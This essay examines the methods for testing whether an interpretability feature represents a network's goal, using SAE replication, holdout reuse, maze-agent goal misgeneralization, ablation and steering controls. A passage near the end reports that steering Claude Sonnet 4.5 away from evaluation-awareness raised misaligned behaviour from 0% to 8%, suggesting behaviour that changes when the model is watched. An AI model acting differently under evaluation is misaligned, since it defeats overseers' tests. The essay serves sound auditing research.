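Separating an agent's aim from its response to a detail of the level requires different kinds of environment. Brown and Young gave their maze agents choices that training never required, such as one between a red ring and a black cross for an agent trained on red crosses. Some pairs of objects included shapes and a colour that no agent had seen. The agents' preferences were consistent, but each object's score was fitted on about 17 of the 23 pairs it appeared in, and every test took place in the same kind of small maze. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether the preferences would hold in a different game.

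Confirming a claim about a training setup requires retrained networks, and few studies have them. Brown and Young trained 108 agents without distractors, but each had its own sequence of goals, so those agents can't show whether training twice on the same sequence would produce the same preferences. Even with retraining, a small sample limits the conclusion. If five out of five retrained mice run to the corner, the true rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Feature numbers also don't match across networks, so feature 4,012 in one doesn't correspond to feature 4,012 in another. The researcher therefore has to rerun the search in each new network or compare behaviour alone.

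### Features that do not recur in a second dictionary

Researchers have studied replication across dictionaries more thoroughly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

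Two SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M with a dictionary of 32,768 features, and 30% on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty on activations were more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of features active.

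A feature that appears in only one dictionary can still have a clear meaning. One feature's label, "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865 out of 1, although the feature paired with it in the second dictionary was almost unrelated. Features that recurred in more dictionaries had higher label scores on average, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur.

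In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. That average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps because the model and dictionary were different and because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors.

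The features that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18% of words and word pieces, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing the unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for their rarity. This is a problem when searching for a goal that rarely comes into play, because its feature is more likely to be unstable.

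An unstable feature may still correspond to something in the network. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different dictionaries lie in much the same region of activation space, which each SAE divides up differently. They confirmed with artificial data that an SAE can recover such a region without recovering any of the individual features that generated it. But the region's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, so finding a direction inside it is weak evidence that the direction matters.

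If a feature recurs in a second sparse autoencoder (SAE), that is good evidence that it is not an accident of the first, but failure to recur is only weak evidence that it is. When a feature doesn't recur, the researcher can still take its direction in the network's activations and test whether activation along that direction predicts the behaviour on fresh inputs. If it does, the relation is real, though it is harder to defend the claim that this particular feature is *the* unit that represents the goal.

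Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many SAEs and built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Searching this dictionary would avoid many unstable candidates, but would probably also miss the rare features most needed to find an unusual goal.

### Goals that rarely show

A rare goal may leave too few cases to split between search and confirmation. Suppose a chatbot discourages users from cancelling a subscription in 6 of 2,000 conversations, and one feature is active in all six. Suppose also that each feature is active in about 10% of conversations, and that the others are unrelated to cancelling. The chance that a given unrelated feature is active in all six is about one in a million, just below the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 features.

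If the researcher splits the conversations so that each half has three cases, about 33 unrelated features will also be active in all three cases she searches. The real feature ties with them, so it has only about a 59% chance of being among the 20 she carries forward. If she splits at random, there is also a 34% chance that the confirmation half contains two cases or fewer. Even a perfect match would then have a p-value of at least 0.01, which is above the 0.0025 threshold.

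With six cases, testing everything on all the data is clearly better than holding some out for confirmation. *Cross-validation* is a compromise in which a researcher repeatedly holds out a different small part of the data and searches the rest. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that she has to redo the selection every time. With so few cases, each round may select a different feature, so she learns how well her procedure works but not whether a particular feature is real.

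The best remedy is to test more cases. She knows what to look for after the search, so she can write 50 new conversations in which the user wants to cancel. These would show her what the feature does in such conversations, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

### Confirmation sets wear out with use

A researcher whose 20 candidates all fail will be tempted to choose 20 more and test them on the same confirmation set. If the first results influence her second choice, the set is no longer independent of the search.

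In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who uses held-out data to choose variables. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 variables, and labeled every example at random with one of two labels, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The analyst kept only variables that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets. The held-out score was too high because the selection favored variables that matched the held-out labels by chance, and the small chance correlations of 500 variables added up.

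The damage from reusing held-out data depends on how much the analyst learns from each check. If the results so far have given the analyst $k$ bits of information, the analysis can have taken at most $2^k$ different paths, so a false finding's chance of passing rises by at most a factor of $2^k$. That factor is about 1,000 for a p-value with three decimal places, which gives about 10 bits, and 2 for a pass or fail result, which gives one.

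Dwork and colleagues use this idea, and methods from data privacy, to make a *reusable holdout*. In their algorithm Thresholdout, the analyst asks for the average of some quantity:

1. If the training and held-out averages are close, the analyst receives the training average and learns only that they agree.
2. If they differ, the analyst receives the held-out average with random noise added, and one unit of a fixed budget is gone.
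3. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

In the simulation, the analyst using Thresholdout got an accurate estimate of the classifier's true performance. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 variables predictive, the analyst still found a good classifier. The simulation used less noise than the proof requires, so the proof's guarantee does not cover it, but the results are evidence that the method works in practice.

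Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, think Thresholdout reveals too much about the held-out data for an analyst who wants only one or a few true findings and will propose many false ones. In their scheme, she learns only whether each hypothesis passes. Until one does, every answer is "fail", which she could have assumed in advance, so her sequence of hypotheses doesn't depend on the held-out data. A Bonferroni correction for the maximum number of attempts is therefore enough. Raising that maximum from 20 to 500 lowers the p-value threshold from 0.0025 to 0.0001, but she needs only about 56% more data to keep an 80% chance of confirming a given real feature.

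After a success, the threshold for later tests has to be roughly 500 times stricter again, because the first pass could have come at any of the 500 attempts. The scheme works only if she doesn't see the p-values. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that journals could keep the held-out data and return only the verdicts. In a model audit, a colleague could do the same.

Interpretability researchers can usually avoid overfitting to a set of confirmation inputs by generating a new set each time. Retrained networks and models with planted goals are harder to replace. Anthropic developed and tested its investigator agent on a single model with a planted goal, and developers who choose tools by their scores on AuditBench's 56 models will gradually overfit to those models too.

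### Held-out data on which two goals agree

Held-out data of the same kind as the training data can't separate a proxy goal from the intended one. If a maze generator always puts the cheese in the corner, testing a mouse on a million held-out mazes from it will confirm equally strongly that the mouse goes to the cheese and that it goes to the corner.

Rare exceptions in the data may not help, because the confirmation set can miss them. If the cheese is away from its usual place in one maze in 1,000, a confirmation set of 200 mazes has an 82% chance of containing none of those mazes.

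The researcher has to build a confirmation set on which the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun with the wall the agent could pass through, after naming the two goals they wanted to separate. Brown and Young could test which property an agent valued by combining every colour with every shape and offering the agent pairs of objects. They could do this because the objects in their mazes differed only in colour and shape, two properties the researchers had chosen.

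Texts differ in many ways, so a researcher who writes conversations that separate approval from politeness, length and agreement may still overlook another property that accompanies approval in all of them. If the chatbot actually pursues that property, the hypothesis that it seeks approval will pass all her tests even though it is false.

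## Ablation as a test of whether a feature drives behaviour

A feature can predict the mouse's destination in new mazes, in retrained networks and in a second dictionary without influencing where the mouse goes. To test for influence, a researcher has to change the feature and see what the mouse does.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A feature is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it weakens the behaviour, and *sufficient* if adding it produces the behaviour in a run that would otherwise lack it. It is *specific* if changing it affects this behaviour much more than unrelated ones, and changing other features by a comparable amount affects this behaviour much less.

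Researchers usually measure necessity and sufficiency by *activation patching*, which Bayat Makou and colleagues describe as three runs of the network:

1. In the clean run, the network processes an ordinary input, and the researcher records its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the network processes an altered input that lacks whatever prompts the behaviour.
3. In the patched run, the researcher copies one component's activation from one run into the other and lets the rest of the network compute as usual.

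Copying a corrupted value into the clean run, called *noising*, tests necessity. Copying a clean value into the corrupted run, called *denoising*, tests sufficiency. If $M$ is a score for the behaviour, two natural measures are

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{M_{\rm clean}-M_{\rm noised}}{M_{\rm clean}-M_{\rm corrupted}},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{M_{\rm denoised}-M_{\rm corrupted}}{M_{\rm clean}-M_{\rm corrupted}}$$

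Each is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if the component accounts for the whole difference between the runs.

Necessity and sufficiency scores can disagree completely. Suppose the mouse turns towards the corner when either of two features is active. Noising one changes nothing, because the other still triggers the turn, so each feature scores 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency. If the mouse turns only when both are active, the scores swap. A researcher who only removes features, one at a time, would miss both in the either-or case.

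Sufficiency scores also depend on how much of the network the researcher leaves running. Some circuit tests keep every outgoing connection of the chosen components, instead of only the chosen connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Specificity is harder to define for a goal than for a skill, because a real goal should have broad effects. When Anthropic steered features that seemed related to gender bias, some also significantly changed age bias, which Anthropic called an off-target effect. But a feature that made a chatbot seek approval should change its flattery, apologies and willingness to criticise all at once. The useful comparison is with behaviours that the goal shouldn't affect, such as arithmetic, and the researcher should list those before looking at the results.

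### What to put in the feature's place

To remove a feature, a researcher has to give it some other value, and each of the common choices can mislead.

Zero ablation, seemingly the simplest kind, may set a channel to a value that the network never produces. Suppose a channel in the mouse's network is at 4 when there is no cheese ahead and at 6 when there is, and a later layer responds to the distance above or below 5. Setting the channel to zero puts it five times as far below 5 as it is when there is no cheese ahead. The mouse may freeze, and a researcher who counts only visits to the corner would record that the mouse had lost its goal. This is less of a problem for SAE features, because most of them are at zero on most inputs.

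Mean ablation replaces a feature's value with its average. If a feature is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the rest, its average of 5 never occurs. If a channel marks the cheese's position in a maze with a bright spot on a grid, its average over many mazes is faint activation spread across the whole grid.

Resampling replaces a feature's value with its value on another input, so the new value is always one that occurs naturally. It may still not fit the rest of the current input, since the cheese's position in one maze may be inside a wall in another. Resampling removes the right information but also adds wrong information, so its effect depends on which other inputs the researcher draws from. An effect that appears under only one ablation method may come from the replacement value rather than the loss of the feature.

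### The maze study of 2023

Mini and colleagues used resampling to look for goals inside the maze network that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the upper right corner. They believed they were the first to pinpoint goal representations in a network that chooses actions.

Mini and colleagues began with the mouse's behaviour, choosing from 11 candidate distances the three that together predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. Ten candidates measured the distance between two landmarks, either in a straight line or along the maze's paths, and the other was the cheese's distance from the bottom left. Six candidates each predicted better than always guessing "cheese", which would score 71.4%, but they overlapped heavily. Mini and colleagues fitted all six together on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three whose coefficients never changed sign. Dropping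 the other three lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.4%. When they fitted the same three distances to 13 networks trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes, 35 of the 39 coefficients were negative, meaning that the mouse was less likely to reach cheese that was further away.

Mini and colleagues chose the predictors using the same mazes on which they measured the predictors' accuracy. This is circular, but with 11 candidates and 5,239 mazes it is unlikely to have inflated the accuracy much. Their conclusion that the network pursues several goals depending on the context is less certain. A mouse that wanted only cheese would also reach distant cheese less often if it could see cheese only nearby and otherwise tried the corner because cheese used to be there.

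Mini and colleagues looked through 128 channels inside the network, each a 16 × 16 grid, and picked by eye 11 whose bright spots moved with the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with values from other mazes and checked whether the most likely action changed at the *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. The 11% suggests that the channels also affect behaviour through something other than the cheese's position, as Mini and colleagues acknowledge.

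The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a strength they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation. They measured the effect on 100 mazes, so tuning on one of them can't explain much of it.

The researchers scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the direct route to the target square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.65 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong step only about 1% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The mouse was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to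 the upper right corner.

### Did the other 117 channels serve as controls?

In a small additional test in an appendix, Mini and colleagues resampled a random set of 11 of the other 117 channels and measured the average change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 "cheese" channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
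| 11 random others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Letting the cheese's position vary increased the effect of the cheese channels but not of the other channels, which supports the claim that the cheese channels carry the cheese's position. But the cheese channels also had the larger effect when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues warn that their selection may have favoured channels with more influence on actions in general. A fairer control would use channels with equal influence when the cheese is in the same place. The experiment also used only one control set. By the counting formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a researcher needs at least 19, all with a smaller effect, to reach p = 0.05. The comparison of 40% with 11% had no control channels.

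### What an open search would have found

Mini and colleagues knew beforehand that the mouse might be drawn to the cheese or to the corner. They recognised the moving spots because they knew where the cheese was, and they could hold its position fixed while changing the rest of the maze.

A researcher without that knowledge could still have resampled every channel from random mazes and ranked the channels by how much the mouse's behaviour changed. The cheese channels would probably have ranked high, along with any channels that track walls or the mouse's own position. She could then have reported that behaviour depends on these channels, but she couldn't have run the test that gave the 40% and 11% figures until somebody had suggested that some channels track the cheese.

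She might also have missed the mouse's tendency to head for the top-right corner. Cheese channels stand out because their bright spots move from maze to maze, but a mouse that always heads for the same corner doesn't need a moving spot. Scanning for moving spots is therefore better suited to finding the intended goal than the proxy. To influence the corner-seeking, Mini and colleagues had to design an input. They altered a maze so that the mouse could reach a higher point at the top right, and subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's to get a vector. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. The vector therefore passes something like a test of sufficiency but fails a test of necessity.

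*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer, where many channels amount to instructions such as "go up" or "go right". When the cheese was outside the region used in training, these channels often indicated the way to the corner. Even in this layer, the proxy appears as a set of movement directions, and a researcher still has to work out what they have in common.

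Later studies of game-playing agents have run larger or more precise tests. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Adding the vector that a probe had learned for "never" to squares on a short route changed the agent's plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tested its edits on 24,000 situations from difficult benchmark levels, which it contrasts with the 200 handmade levels in another study. Both studies concern plans, and neither had to discover a goal because the rules of Sokoban fix it.

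### Why a change in behaviour does not identify a goal

The inference from an ablation to a goal has several steps:

1. Ablating the feature changes the behaviour.
2. If ablating a feature changes a behaviour, the network normally uses that feature to produce it.
3. If the network uses a feature to produce a behaviour that looks like pursuing an end, the feature represents that end as a goal.
4. So the feature is the goal.

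General damage and patching illusions are counterexamples to the second step, and perception is a counterexample to the third. Backup pathways cause the opposite mistake by making a feature that matters seem irrelevant.

### General damage and random directions

Almost any large enough change to a network's activations will change its behaviour. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the characters that a language model can adopt, steered the model with 50 random directions at each of three layers. A direction passed the study's test if it had a consistent effect across most of a set of prompts. At the three layers, 36, 30 and 20 of the 50 directions passed, so passing was weak evidence that a feature meant anything. The kind of effect was more informative, because none of the random directions produced any of the behaviours that the study associates with the model's usual assistant character.

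Steering can also damage a model even when it has the intended effect. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports that steering a trained model away from a bad trait reversed the personality change but also made the model less intelligent.

Random directions are a useful control, because they show how much of an effect comes merely from disturbing the network. They have given varied results:

- *Angular Steering* (2025) found that steering within a random plane had little or no effect on refusals in five of six models.
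- *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that one random direction lowered the rate of an outcome labelled "social" by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The direction that the researchers had found still beat it by a wide margin. At the lower of those strengths, steering one way raised the rate 23.7 points above the random direction's, and steering the other way put it 17.8 points below.
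- *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) steered language models with features chosen for their meaning, to see whether this produced misaligned answers. The average of each feature's best rate was 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% in three models. For 50 random features per model, it was 0.06%, 0.06% and 0.20%.

The emergent-misalignment study drew its random control features from the same pool as the chosen ones, the 200 features that had shifted most. This is a stricter control than using random directions in the activations. In this comparison, choosing features by meaning helped, although many of the chosen features still failed.

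In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They took pairs of examples in which the language model Qwen3-14B either did or didn't defer to a user at the expense of the truth, and averaged the difference in activations. This gave a direction that should make the model less sycophantic, which they compared with 960 control directions.

Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues matched side effects instead. They scaled every vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, as measured by

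$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\rm steered}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is an unrelated prompt, $p$ gives the model's ordinary predictions and KL is a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero if they are identical. Every direction had κ between 0.09 and 0.11. At that level, the found direction shifted the model's preference for the truthful answer by 4.23 on average.

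| Control directions (320 of each) | Effect exceeded by 5% of them | Number stronger than the found direction | Share closely aligned with it (cosine similarity ≥ 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Average of the same pairs with signs flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

About one random direction in twenty had more than half the found direction's effect, so comparing a steered model only with an unsteered one would greatly exaggerate how much the direction's meaning contributes. The found direction had a larger effect than all the random ones and every direction within the main directions of variation. Its effect was not significantly larger than that of the sign-flipped averages at the 0.01 level that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance (p = 0.016).

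Luo and colleagues then examined why some controls beat the direction they were testing. If most of the pairs differ along roughly the same line, flipping the signs of some differences mainly changes how far the average lies along that line and in which direction. Rescaling removes the difference in length, so the control is often nearly the same as the direction under test. All four controls that beat it had a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.80. A purely random direction is too easy to beat, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is almost at right angles to any given direction. They therefore recommend reporting how similar the controls are to the direction under test.

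The average also hid failures on at least seven of the 128 test questions, where the found direction pushed the model the wrong way by 1.5 or more. The study covered one behaviour and one way of building directions, and its accuracy gains did not carry over to independent data.

A test by Anthropic shows why such controls matter for safety claims. *Tim Hua's Shortform* and *Balancing rigor and utility* both describe how, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic steered it away from representations of being under evaluation. According to *Balancing rigor and utility*, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%. The model may have behaved well before the steering because it recognised the test, or the steering may have damaged whatever normally keeps it well behaved. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring the rate when the model is steered along random directions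 with equal side effects. If that rate were also about 8%, awareness of the evaluation would explain none of the rise.

Even if a direction outperforms every control, other directions may have the same effect. If some direction has no effect on the layers after the edit, adding any amount of it to a steering vector gives a different vector that works equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that large families of steering vectors cannot be distinguished by behaviour for similar reasons. A researcher can therefore say that a direction drives the behaviour, but not that it is the one direction in which the model represents the goal.

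### Perception rather than aim

The cheese channels had a larger effect than their controls, so the network probably uses them, but this doesn't show that they represent a goal. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes it had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. In their summary, they describe the channels as "passing messages about where the cheese is".

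Channel 55 supplies a location, and some other part of the network determines whether the mouse approaches it. The same location would also guide a mouse that ran away from cheese, so editing the channel would redirect that mouse too, but in the opposite direction.

The circuit that draws the mouse to wherever the spot appears could reasonably be called a goal. One could argue that wanting has to consist of parts that aren't themselves wants, and that in so small a network this circuit is all that wanting cheese could be. But that argument applies to the whole circuit, so it wouldn't justify calling one channel or feature the goal.

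A researcher can test for an aim by checking whether an edit changes what the network pursues while what it perceives stays the same. Brown and Young's agents would suit this test because each of their test mazes contains two objects. If an edit makes an agent choose the ring over the cross wherever they are, and probes can still read both positions from its activations, the edit has probably changed a preference. If the agent chooses the ring only because it no longer detects the cross, the edit has changed its perception.

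### Patching along a direction that the network does not use

Researchers often replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns, citing 2023 work by Makelov and colleagues, that this can produce an illusion by activating alternate pathways.

A small invented example shows how. Suppose a layer has two numbers, $(x_1, x_2)$. When the cheese is on the left, $x_1 = 1$, and when it is on the right, $x_1 = -1$, but later layers ignore $x_1$. They do respond to $x_2$, which is always 0. The researcher patches along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, from a maze with cheese on the left into one with cheese on the right:

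1. The left maze has activations $(1, 0)$, which lie $1/\sqrt2$ along the diagonal.
2. The right maze has activations $(-1, 0)$, which lie $-1/\sqrt2$ along it.
3. To match the left maze, the patch has to move the right maze's activations $\sqrt2$ along the diagonal, which adds $(1, 1)$.
4. The result is $(0, 1)$, so $x_2$ has changed from 0 to 1 and the later layers respond.

The diagonal tracks the cheese, and patching it changes the behaviour, yet the network never uses it to find the cheese. Copying the left maze's entire activation gives $(1, 0)$, which has no effect. Researchers should therefore be suspicious when patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole layer.

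A similar problem affects *causal abstraction*, in which a researcher writes down a simple algorithm and looks for a translation between its variables and the network's activations. For the mouse, the algorithm might be "locate the cheese, then take the shortest path". If swapping activations between inputs changes the output as swapping the algorithm's variables would, the algorithm counts as a description of the network. But a flexible enough translation can compute the algorithm itself, even if the network does not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Sutter and colleagues (2025) for the finding that such methods can produce explanations even for random networks. A researcher who fits a translation should also fit an equally flexible one to a copy of the network with random weights and check whether it works as well.

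### Backup pathways

An ablation may also fail to change behaviour even though the feature matters. In the *hydra effect*, which McGrath and colleagues described in 2023, other parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes one. Suppose a feature normally adds 10 to the score for moving towards the corner. When a researcher ablates it, a later component that usually adds nothing adds 8, so the measured effect is only 2. If the researcher holds the later component at its value from the run without ablation, she measures the full 10.

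Arghal and colleagues may have seen something similar in GPT-OSS-20B, the language model whose activations contained a coarse map of its maze. They replaced activations at one layer with those from a run in which the model or the target was somewhere else. They used only pairs of runs that had different correct moves and in which the model had moved correctly both times. None of the 456 attempts changed the model's action.

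This doesn't show whether the model uses the map. The target's position is in the prompt, so later layers can retrieve it again, and the model may represent it at several layers at once. Arghal and colleagues also ran a control in which the action shouldn't change, and it stayed the same in all 144 cases, but a patch that never has any effect would also pass. They say that finding the smallest intervention that changes the model's action needs further work.

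Ablating any single feature may therefore leave a model's goal intact if the model has many redundant parts, just as a network can often work without any one connection in a circuit. In the either-or example, denoising would have revealed both features. Ablating them together would also have worked, but researchers running a search don't know which features to combine.

### Ablating thousands of features

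Ablating every feature in a dictionary is a search, with the same risk of false findings as a search through correlations. Suppose a chatbot tries to sell something in 30% of conversations, and no feature affects this. A researcher ablates each of 32,768 features in turn and has 100 new conversations with the chatbot each time. For at least one feature, the chatbot will probably try to sell something in 13 or fewer of the 100 conversations by chance, compared with the expected 30. The usual corrections apply here too, including Khera's e-values.

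The correction is harder to apply if removing almost any feature damages the model enough to change its behaviour slightly, because nearly every feature will then pass the test given enough data. To account for this, the researcher can compare each feature with others that are about as active and whose removal disturbs unrelated predictions about as much.

Checking for backup pathways means ablating features together, which makes the family of tests far larger. A dictionary of 32,768 features contains about 537 million pairs, more than most teams could ablate. Testing the 190 pairs among 20 candidates from an earlier search is feasible, but it would miss a pair if neither member had made the list. An open search for sets like Mini and colleagues' 11 channels would be larger still, since 128 channels contain about 2.4 quadrillion sets of 11.

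### Criteria for a goal claim

Each criterion in the table excludes a different error, so passing one can't make up for failing another.

| Criterion | Test | Error it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | The effect recurs on new inputs, at a threshold corrected for every feature the researcher ablated | Chance |
| Necessity | The behaviour weakens under at least two kinds of ablation | A feature that the network doesn't use, or an effect of one unnatural value |
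| Sufficiency | Restoring the feature in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back | A part that the behaviour needs but that doesn't determine its direction, such as "wall ahead" |
| Stronger than controls | The effect exceeds that of random directions and comparable features with equal side effects | General damage |
| Spares other skills | The agent can still reach other targets, and a chatbot can still do arithmetic | A shared ability |
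| Changes the choice | With perception intact, the edit changes which end the agent pursues, and the agent finds a new route when the old one closes | Perception, or a fixed habit |
| Ordinary pathway | Patching the whole layer also has the effect | A patching illusion |
| Fails on a null model | The same method finds no such effect in a network without the goal | A method flexible enough to explain anything |

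A feature can carry the goal and still fail a test of necessity if it has a backup. Such a failure counts against the claim that the feature carries the goal only once the researcher has tried denoising and has ablated the feature together with its most likely backups.

The cheese channels do fairly well by this standard. Resampling them changed the mouse's actions, editing them redirected it, and they did better than the one set of control channels, though the margin was small and the test covered only 30 mazes. They fall short on the choice criterion, since subtracting the cheese vector had mostly the same effect as hiding the cheese. The evidence supports the claim that the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, which is weaker than the claim that they contain the goal of getting it.
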